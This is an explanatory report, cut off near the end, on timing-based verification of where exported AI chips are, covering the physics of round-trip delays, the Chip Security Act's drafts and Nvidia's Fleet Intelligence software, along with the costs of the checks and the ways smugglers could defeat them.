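# Delay-based location verification of AI chips and how a covert programme could defeat it

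## What is delay-based location verification, and why check AI chips this way?

Delay-based location verification checks roughly where an AI chip is by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. Researchers and some members of the US Congress want to use the method to detect when a chip sold to a buyer in one country ends up in another.

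In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the idea with the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The version here adds some invented numbers. Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur has bought the chip lawfully, and a server in the city sends it a challenge, a random number that the chip has to sign and return. A signal in optical fibre can cover at most about 100 km and back in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, which rules out China, nearly twice as far away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, or it could be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested or indirect connection. The late reply means only that the server's operator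 can no longer rule China out, which is a reason to question the buyer or send an inspector.

The server in this example is a landmark server, and the time from its challenge to the chip's reply is the round-trip time (RTT). The longest RTT that the operator accepts, here 10 milliseconds, is the time limit. The signature is as important as the timing, because without it any computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer in the chip's place. Recent AI chips hold a secret attestation key, which a chip can use for remote attestation, that is, to prove cryptographically to a distant party which chip it is and what software it runs. Some writers, and the bills in Congress, call the whole method "ping-based", after the ping, a short message that a computer sends to see how fast another one replies.

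The idea is close to becoming law in some form. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location checks on exported AI chips.

### The export rules and the gap after the sale

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, which operators install by the thousand in racks of servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the US controls target these data-centre GPUs and mostly don't cover the graphics cards in gaming PCs.

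The controls began on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export rules. Broadly, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to China (including Hong Kong) or Macau, or to a company headquartered there. The rules also cover re-exports from third countries and transfers within a country, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so reselling a chip from Malaysia to China is as unlawful as shipping it there directly.

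A licence requirement is not always a ban. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Nvidia's H20 and H200 were subject to case-by-case review, while the H100 and the newer Blackwell family remained forbidden. Here, a restricted country is one to which export of a given chip is barred or needs a licence, and a permitted site is a place where that chip may lawfully be.

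Malaysia now fits both descriptions. Since 19 November 2026, chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed a licence (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). BIS thinks too many chips are diverted from these countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or parent company, provided the exporter files reports. If the Kuala Lumpur data centre bought chips today, it would need either a licence or an American owner to count as a permitted site.

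Once the government has granted a licence, it has little means of seeing what happens to the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives two reasons in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, so the chips may never pass through a place where US police or customs officers could inspect them. The designer also often doesn't sell to the final user. A chip may go from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, then to a reseller, and a smuggler needs only one of those companies to be dishonest. Grunewald, writing in Transformer, describes a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000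 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

BIS tries to trace exported chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures of violations, and visits to buyers abroad. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. But a tracker covers only one shipment, and presumably only until somebody unpacks the shipment or finds the tracker. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the initial export. A check that involves the chip itself, and that officials can repeat months after the sale, would fill part of that gap.

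### Why not GPS?

The obvious way to locate an AI chip is to give it a satellite receiver like the one in a phone. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) compares this approach with two alternatives, and the comparison has shaped much of the later debate.

A device using GPS works out its own position from satellite signals and reports it. GPS is by far the most precise option, usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but it works poorly in data centres because the signals need a fairly clear path from the sky and the buildings are full of metal and radio interference. Forgery is a worse problem. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a receiver cannot distinguish a satellite from a nearby transmitter imitating one. Brass and Aarne cite a 2018 demonstration that cost about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course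 in 2013 without its instruments showing anything wrong. A chip smuggler would have an easier job than either, since he controls the building and can put the transmitter next to the rack. Receivers that resist such forgery exist as research designs, but they need extra parts, such as several antennas or gyroscopes, and a cutting-edge chip has little room for them. The encrypted GPS frequencies are reserved for military use.

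A verifier could instead infer the device's position from its internet (IP) address, the wifi networks in range or the nearest cell towers. In a city, under good conditions, this is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. Using wifi or cell towers typically means adding an antenna to the chip, and IP addresses are easy to disguise because a proxy or virtual private network (VPN) makes traffic appear to come from its server's location. IAPS cites a working attack, costing less than $120, on this kind of location data.

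An IP address is weak evidence of where a chip is. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are under stringent export licensing, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the internet at IP addresses in China. Lava called the location "not definitive", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, because somebody could be routing traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. A smuggler would do the reverse, routing traffic from chips in China through another country so that they appeared to be there.

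Timing the reply is much less precise. IAPS puts its precision at between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the number of landmark servers nearby. Its advantage is that the landmark server measures the delay with its own clock, whereas GPS and IP checks rely on information that the chip's holder can fake. The holder can interfere mainly by delaying the reply, which makes the chip look further away and so rarely helps a smuggler. A smuggler can make the chip look slightly closer by using dark fibre, leased private lines that avoid the detours and queues of the public internet, and much closer by extracting the attestation key. Brass and Aarne acknowledge that the method can be cheated, but doing so takes more than a $200 transmitter.

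The method also requires little of the chip. Brass and Aarne think the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's products could probably support it after a firmware update, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Most of the work is in installing, securing and maintaining the landmark servers.

CSET's researchers reached a similar view after comparing a wider range of methods than Brass and Aarne had, including inventory software and inspections in person, by post and by video. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The team then modelled costs across more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which inspections caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. These are simulations, and nobody yet has field data from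 a mandatory scheme to check them against. The researchers also say that delay checks have serious limitations and want inspections as a follow-up.

No method of locating a chip, however precise, can show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. BIS has in effect conceded this by writing a separate rule. Since November 2026 a seller has needed a licence to supply any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is about 750 H100s' worth, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Enforcing that rule means looking at customer records, because a delay check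 can only help detect smuggled hardware.

### Ruling out a country is easier than finding a chip

People often use "tracking" to describe two different tasks, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country and finding a chip that might be anywhere. IAPS treats these as separate problems and thinks only methods for the first are ready for use.

One fast reply to a landmark server in the right place is enough to rule out China. A detour or other network delay may make a chip in its declared location miss the time limit and cause a false alarm, but it cannot make a chip in Shenzhen reply as quickly as one in Kuala Lumpur. The holder also gains nothing by deliberately slowing the reply.

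To locate a chip, a verifier combines the RTTs from several landmark servers. Each RTT gives a circle that the chip must lie within, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. Detours can make the location much less precise because each one enlarges a circle. Brass and Aarne trace a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. In their data, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. Using several servers also makes deliberate delay useful to a cheat, who can shift the chip's apparent position by slowing his replies to some servers and not others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

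Brass and Aarne expected that ruling out restricted countries would take several dozen landmark servers at most, with few in the Americas, Africa or Western Europe and more in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and would cost less than $1 million in total over several years. Good accuracy everywhere might take a few hundred servers; AI Frontiers puts the number below 500. The $1 million estimate may be too low. Transformer attributes to IAPS a later figure of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, though renting capacity from cloud companies could reduce that.

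Finding a chip that has failed the check is harder than detecting the failure. A late reply indicates that something may be wrong with a particular serial number from a particular sale, but gives very little indication of which building to visit. An official trying to recover the chip would probably start with the buyer. A registry recording who bought each chip and where it is meant to be would help, and IAPS recommends one. A record of past replies could also show a sudden jump in a chip's usual RTT, which might mean that someone has moved it, or only that the data centre has changed its internet provider.

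### Who would be trying to cheat?

How secure the check has to be depends on the opponent. IAPS uses three classes of opponent from earlier work on chip security by Aarne, Fist and Withers. A minimally adversarial party, such as an American technology company, spends little on attacks and badly wants to avoid discovery. Even GPS might be enough for this class, since the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. A covertly adversarial party will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid being caught. This class includes shell companies and large firms with suspicious ties to a hostile government, and stopping them takes exceptionally secure hardware or software. An openly adversarial party spends very heavily and doesn't care who finds out. Brass and Aarne have in mind rogue states and their intelligence agencies, and think only provably secure technology would stop them.

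A commercial smuggler is covertly adversarial, but if Grunewald is right that the shell companies vanish once the goods have moved, an alarm some weeks later would point to a firm that no longer exists. The smuggler's risk is losing the route, the supplier or the next shipment, so the speed of the response matters a good deal.

A covert programme, meaning a secret effort that a state runs or backs to assemble AI computing power in breach of export controls or a treaty, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. It has the money and engineers of an openly adversarial state, but while it depends on secrecy, it has a covert party's reasons to avoid raising an alarm. The case for delay checks depends on those reasons. Brass and Aarne expect the checks to deter covertly adversarial parties, who would struggle to keep every chip's apparent location plausible all the time. They expect the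 checks only to raise costs for openly adversarial parties and occasionally catch them. A covert programme could suddenly become openly adversarial once it has enough chips or somebody exposes it.

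## What would the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software require?

A covert programme has to beat whichever check the law or the chipmaker imposes, which may not be a delay check. Under the Chip Security Act, delay checks would be one of several accepted ways to show that a chip has not gone to a restricted country. Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, reportedly times a chip's replies, but Nvidia launched it as an optional management tool for customers.

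### How the bill changed

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the first version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the bill gave companies six months to put a "location verification mechanism" on advanced chips subject to export controls, and required exporters to tell BIS about any diversion or tampering. Cotton presented the checks as a way both to stop smuggling and to sell more chips abroad. The Trump administration had just confirmed that it would rescind a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports. The bill also required the Commerce Department to make annual recommendations for three years on how to make the remaining controls more flexible.

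A House version followed on 15 May. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists eight sponsors, four from each party, starting with Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

Two months later, the House version was much milder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text dated 15 July, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, and its definition of a mechanism included audits of the buyer's site. An exporter could therefore comply without modifying the chip.

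The bill's aim narrowed as well. The July draft still called for mechanisms that "implement location verification", but by June 2026 Huizenga's text called instead for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Under that wording, it is enough to show that a chip is not in China or another listed country, without knowing where it is. This suits delay checks, which are much better at ruling out a country than at locating a chip.

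The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued for the bill by citing his committee's conclusion that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model. He also cited the Justice Department's charges earlier in March against three people for conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

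The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the House version in June. In July *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's managers would add the bill to their version, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. By early November all three bills were in the Senate version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

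Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, is under criminal investigation in the US for suspected smuggling to China. It says that it complies with export law.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had received "minimal changes" and that the full package would appear within days. Congress still had to vote on it. The White House often asks for changes at this stage, and a year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, had got a different chip bill taken out. On the morning of Scott's decision, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quoted an advocate, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, which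 Scott's approval presumably raised.

### What the June 2026 text requires

The best guide to the bill's contents is Huizenga's amendment of 28 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), although the negotiated wording may differ from it. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The definition includes:

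- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements accounting for every chip, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm that the Secretary considers reliable;
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

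The act joins these options with "or", so Commerce could implement it without any landmark servers. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement each year, while a local reseller's customers might have to answer pings.

As a condition of the statements, the American company has to keep continuous and secure control over the chips, including during repair and disposal. The drafters were probably thinking of chips that are recorded as broken or scrapped when they leave a data centre but turn up working somewhere else.

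Any of these mechanisms might catch a crude diversion. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the US arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If the accusation is true, an auditor at the declared sites would have found no servers, and a landmark server near those sites would have received no reply or a late one.

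The full timetable runs well past the one-year deadline. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends, until late September to propose regulations and until the end of the year to finish them. The requirement binds only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, and it covers only techniques feasible on the date of enactment. Commerce would also have to study possible improvements within two years and estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. It could then require stronger mechanisms up to two years after finishing the study, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030.

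The bill covers AI chips for data centres, and the computers containing them, by their export classification numbers (mainly 3A090 and 4A090). It excludes central processing units, network switches and anything that its maker doesn't design or market for data centres. It also doesn't apply inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips for an American data centre and secretly ship them abroad without arranging the mechanism required of a lawful exporter. Chips already installed abroad seem to be exempt until their owner re-exports or transfers them, so a covert programme that collected its chips before the rule took effect might never be subject to it.

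The June 2026 text describes a wider reporting duty than the July 2025 draft but does not require Commerce to impose it. Suppose 2,000 chips in the Kuala Lumpur data centre stop responding. Under the 2025 draft, the holder of the export licence had to tell BIS promptly about "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering. Silence might not have counted, since a network fault could explain it. Under the 2026 text, the trigger is any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, which would include silence and probably late replies. But the final rule only "may" contain this duty, so Commerce could satisfy the act and never hear about the 2,000 chips. If the rule did include the duty, companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting.

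The act would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, much like the registry that IAPS recommends, and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply information for it. Commerce could waive the act's requirements altogether, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that lack such checks. It would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

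### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia was working on a location check well before Congress came close to requiring one. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had been demonstrating the feature privately for some months. It would be an optional software update. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay to servers run by Nvidia. The feature relies on confidential computing, a set of functions in recent GPUs that protect data while the chip processes it and support remote attestation.

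Nvidia's own statement instead described a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring the health, integrity and inventory of a data centre's GPUs, which an honest operator might want anyway. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool, by then called Fleet Intelligence, could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require certain cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds, to use the previously optional software so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they hold and where. The company also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre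 GPUs. That is a large trial for this field, although smugglers may have moved several times as many chips in 2024 and 2025.

It is still unclear how the software determines a chip's location. The official's remark in 2025 is good evidence that delay plays a part. Coverage of the November announcement describes a tool that verifies chips' identity and location, but doesn't explain whether it also uses IP addresses or whether the chip signs the reply that Nvidia times. These details greatly affect how an operator could fool it. If Nvidia's server sends a fresh challenge and times a reply signed by the chip, the operator can't simply make up an answer. If a program on the operator's own computer measures the delay or looks up an IP address and sends in the result, the operator controls the evidence, as he would with GPS.

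It is also unclear which chips the software supports. In December 2025, Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, the newest generation then on sale, and was exploring support for the older Hopper chips (such as the H100 and H200) and Ampere chips (such as the A100). The November coverage does not break down the 100,000 GPUs by generation. If the older chips remain unsupported, the software will not cover a large share of the chips already smuggled.

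Nvidia can require neoclouds to run the software because they want to keep buying its chips. It has no such leverage over a company in Shenzhen that bought GPUs from a smuggler, and that company would presumably not install the agent. But Fleet Intelligence could still reveal that chips are missing from the original buyer's inventory. If a neocloud in Singapore has bought 10,000 GPUs and only 7,000 appear there, Nvidia and the Commerce Department know whom to ask about the other 3,000.

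Fleet Intelligence might also satisfy the Chip Security Act. The June text doesn't specify who must run a "trusted landmark server", so Nvidia's servers could qualify if Commerce trusts them. Otherwise, Commerce could accept the software under the catch-all option. Eastland describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and Nvidia's product offers both. This arrangement would be awkward because Nvidia would be policing customers whose orders it wants.

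### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, the month of the committee vote. It called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster has since given a different account of Nvidia's own view. According to Infobae, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster, as a sponsor of the bill, has an interest in its being true. But Nvidia had been demonstrating a delay-based feature for months before the association sent its objection, and it now requires some customers to run software that, according to Nvidia, verifies where their chips are. The claim that verification is "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, at least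 for recent chips and cooperative operators.

The objection that location verification is untested is stronger. The prototype on H100s showed that the basic exchange works, but a demonstration can't show how many false alarms a compulsory scheme would produce across hundreds of data centres with different internet connections, or how quickly anyone would resolve them. The 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence might by now provide some of that evidence. They would provide less evidence about cheating, since most of their owners presumably chose to install the software and had no reason to defeat it.

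Critics also doubt that the checks would withstand an opponent who actively tries to defeat them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls geolocation technologies brittle and untested at scale, and notes that a position is easy to fake if the device reports it or a verifier infers it from the layout of the network. Similar weaknesses led IAPS to prefer timing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises a harder problem. The version of the bill it examined did not specify how to verify a location once an attacker had broken into the protected part of the chip that produces the proof.

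The Foundation for American Innovation supports the Act, but its paper *The Chip Security Act* accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones built into the hardware. It says the hardware would need significant further research, and argues that pings are a cheap deterrent in the meantime, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing if the smuggler has to deal with each chip separately. It is weaker if a single piece of equipment or one altered version of the firmware can serve the whole building, because the cost per chip then falls as the data centre grows.

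The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require any physical change to a chip for location checks, so for now the checks will rely on software. This means they can start quickly, but the first generation will depend on whatever security existing chips already have.

### Backdoors and kill switches

The other main objection is that a location check might weaken the chip or give someone else control over it. China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, giving the US hidden access to systems that use its chips. Nvidia firmly denies this, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

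American critics have a related worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption chip that the authorities could unlock. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. CSIS fears that careless rules could erode the trust that helps American companies sell chips worldwide.

The comparison with Clipper is weak for a pure delay check, because neither the challenge nor the signed reply needs to contain customer data or give the server any power over the chip. The check reveals that a particular chip is switched on and its approximate maximum distance from the server. Fleet Intelligence also monitors GPU health and inventory, so a customer who doesn't want Nvidia or the US government to know how many chips it is running has a reason to object. Extra code on the chip or the host computer can also contain ordinary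 security flaws. Under the June text, Commerce must examine that risk when it considers stronger mechanisms. TRT World reports that security specialists think a location check need not compromise the chip or its owner's confidentiality.

Kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area, are separate from location verification, and the act wouldn't direct Commerce to require either. In the June text, nothing in the act may "be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill's supporters have overstated this clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the act doesn't ban Nvidia from building a kill switch, and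 it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers as they are.

Under the clause, a smuggled chip would keep working at full speed even if it failed the check or never responded to it. Foster wants to change this and says he will propose operating licences next year. These are time-limited authorisations, and a chip without one would stop working or slow down. Each advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

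### What the options would cost

In September 2026, CSET concluded that pinging was the cheapest of the options in the bill, according to Infobae, which did not report the costs behind the ranking. The finding fits the CSET simulations in which inspections were never cheaper than delay checks.

The highest estimate for a worldwide network is $12.5 million a year. Divided among the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, that is roughly $125 a year per chip, for chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If the network covered a million chips, it would be $12.50. Pinging each chip every day instead of every month would add very little. These figures leave out the cost of Nvidia's engineering work and, probably more important, of the staff who would have to follow up late or missing replies.

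Inspections have no such economies of scale, because somebody has to travel to each site repeatedly to count the chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls them effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that BIS, which has few staff for the number of chips in circulation, could accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. A signed statement from an American operator costs the government almost nothing, but its reliability depends on the operator's honesty and record-keeping.

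The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the bill's cost to BIS at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would cover the equivalent of ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate has no line for landmark servers or a large inspection programme, so it can't be used to compare their costs. It also leaves out what the mechanisms would cost companies that need an export licence, because the budget office doesn't count the conditions of a licence as a government mandate. The total is low mostly because exporters and their customers would pay for the mechanisms.

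Pings cannot verify the location of chips in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these "air-gapped" sites, and the bill would allow them. A covert programme would probably notice this exception. If Commerce let offline sites rely on an annual audit, a front company could pass the audit in January and ship the chips in February, and the next count would not be due until the following January.

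## How does a signal's delay limit where a chip can be?

A delay check works because a signal needs time to travel. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a chip is d kilometres from the landmark server, the challenge takes at least d/200 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes at least as long to come back. The RTT therefore can't be less than d/100 milliseconds, which gives a limit on the distance:

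distance in km ≤ 100 × RTT in milliseconds

The limit still holds if the reply takes a slower route than the challenge did, but the longer RTT makes it looser. The time the chip spends signing also loosens it. *AI compute governance*, a forum post about the method, guesses that a signature takes less than a millisecond, which would loosen the limit by up to 100 km. The holder can't have the chip reply early, because the chip must sign a random number that arrives with the challenge.

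Detours, queues and slow hardware can only add to the round-trip time (RTT), so *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes it as one-sided evidence. A short RTT proves that whatever holds the attestation key is near, but a chip in the building next door could also produce a long one.

Each RTT places the chip within a disc around the landmark server that measured it. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 15. The chip must be within 600 km of Singapore and 1,500 km of Bangkok, and the Bangkok disc excludes the part of the Singapore disc south of the equator. A third server can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged, so an extra slow reply does no harm. If a buyer's declared site falls outside even one disc, the chip is not there. If two discs don't overlap, a measurement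 or a server's recorded position is wrong.

### From Tokyo and Shanghai to Osaka

Brass and Aarne's paper for IAPS works through an example with measured delays between real data centres. A Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo, and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. The average delay between the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds one way, an RTT of 9.33, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. (The real distance is about 400 km.)

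The disc excludes China, but only just, since its nearest corner is less than 1,000 km from Osaka. The disc includes part of North Korea, but Brass and Aarne think this hardly matters, because North Korea's connections to the rest of the internet are so poor that a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

The company in the example then resells the chip to a Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. The one-way delay to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, and the limit grows to 4,848 km. Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the disc is far larger than it needs to be to include the chip. It covers both Tokyo and Shanghai, so the verifier can no longer exclude China.

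A signal can travel faster by radio, or by a laser link between satellites, than through fibre. Both carry it at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Brass and Aarne doubt that cheats could easily exploit this, because switching between fibre and radio or laser at each end takes time. But a cautious verifier could use the vacuum speed, which no signal can exceed, and allow 150 km for each millisecond of RTT.

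They don't redo the Tokyo example on that basis, but multiplying 4.665 milliseconds by 300 km per millisecond gives a limit of about 1,400 km, which no longer excludes Shanghai. Excluding Shanghai under the vacuum rule would require a reply within about 9.07 milliseconds, and the honest chip in Tokyo takes 9.33.

Tokyo may be a typical case. After a moderate amount of experimenting with real ping times, Brass and Aarne roughly estimated that the vacuum rule might fail honest chips more than half the time. They don't publish the trials behind this estimate.

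A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, because the reply would no longer have to cross half of Honshu. The choice of speed therefore affects how many servers have to be installed. *AI compute governance* gives an example based on a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. If the restricted border is 900 km from the server, the vacuum rule allows an RTT of 6 milliseconds. If real connections take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, a signal covers only 200 km in that time, so the server has to be within 100 km of the chip.

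### Why real replies are slow

Real delays exceed the ideal by a large and irregular amount. An ideal fibre from Osaka to Shanghai would give an RTT of 13.6 milliseconds, but the measured RTT is 48.5 milliseconds. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), a study of location checks for blockchain networks, reports distances from about 400 km to about 1,500 km for an RTT of 30 milliseconds, while the formula gives a limit of 3,000 km.

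Some of the extra time comes from the route, because cables don't run in straight lines and internet providers send traffic wherever their commercial agreements make it cheap. According to a later design document from IAPS, providers in countries with less developed networks may even send domestic traffic abroad and back. Renting a landmark server from a cloud company can cause a similar problem, because the company may carry the traffic over its own private network before handing it to the chip's provider. The rest of the extra time comes mostly from queues, because routers hold packets when they are busy and some give ordinary pings a low priority.

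Repeated pings help the verifier filter out queueing delay. A queue can only add time, so the shortest of many RTTs is closest to the true travel time, and the verifier can discard the rest. Sheng and colleagues sent 20 packets for each measurement and kept the minimum. IAPS would also keep the minimum, then repeat the measurement over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persisted. Repetition can't remove the delay from a permanent detour, because every packet takes it.

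Calibration is the usual way to account for detours. The landmark servers' locations are known, so pings between them show how far a signal actually gets in a given time. Constraint-based geolocation, which Bamba Gueye and colleagues published in 2004, calibrates each server separately. It plots the delay and distance to every other server and fits a straight line for the greatest distance expected at each delay. Sheng and colleagues replaced the line with a curve that joins the outermost points and never falls as the delay rises. The curve follows the data more closely, so it usually gives a smaller disc. In the 30-millisecond example, calibration would shrink the disc from 3,000 km to roughly 1,500 km.

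Sheng and colleagues used 450 landmark servers to compare how often each method could show that an honest device was within 1,000 km of its declared location. The plain fibre formula worked for about 67% of devices, constraint-based geolocation for about 85% and their own curve for about 95%.

But a calibrated limit, unlike a physical one, depends on how well the landmark servers were connected when they pinged one another. It can fail if a chip has a better connection than they did, for example over private fibre. The version that IAPS proposes is even less reliable, because its curve would lie above only about 95% of the observed points. For the other 5%, the servers were further apart than the curve's limit.

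The forum post suggests another way to remove the effect of congestion from the measurement. The verifier would send an ordinary ping to the chip's internet address as well as the signed challenge, and subtract the ping's RTT from the challenge's. Congestion should affect both, so a large difference would suggest that the challenge had travelled on to somewhere else. This looks like a bad trade to cautious officials, since it gives up the main strength of timing. When only the signed reply is timed, an operator gains nothing by slowing it, but here he could slow the ordinary ping to make the difference disappear. The post acknowledges this risk and suggests comparing the ping with pings to neighbouring addresses.

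### How accurate are the measurements?

An export official needs to know the furthest place where the chip could be, but many published accuracy figures describe how far a best guess is from the chip's true location.

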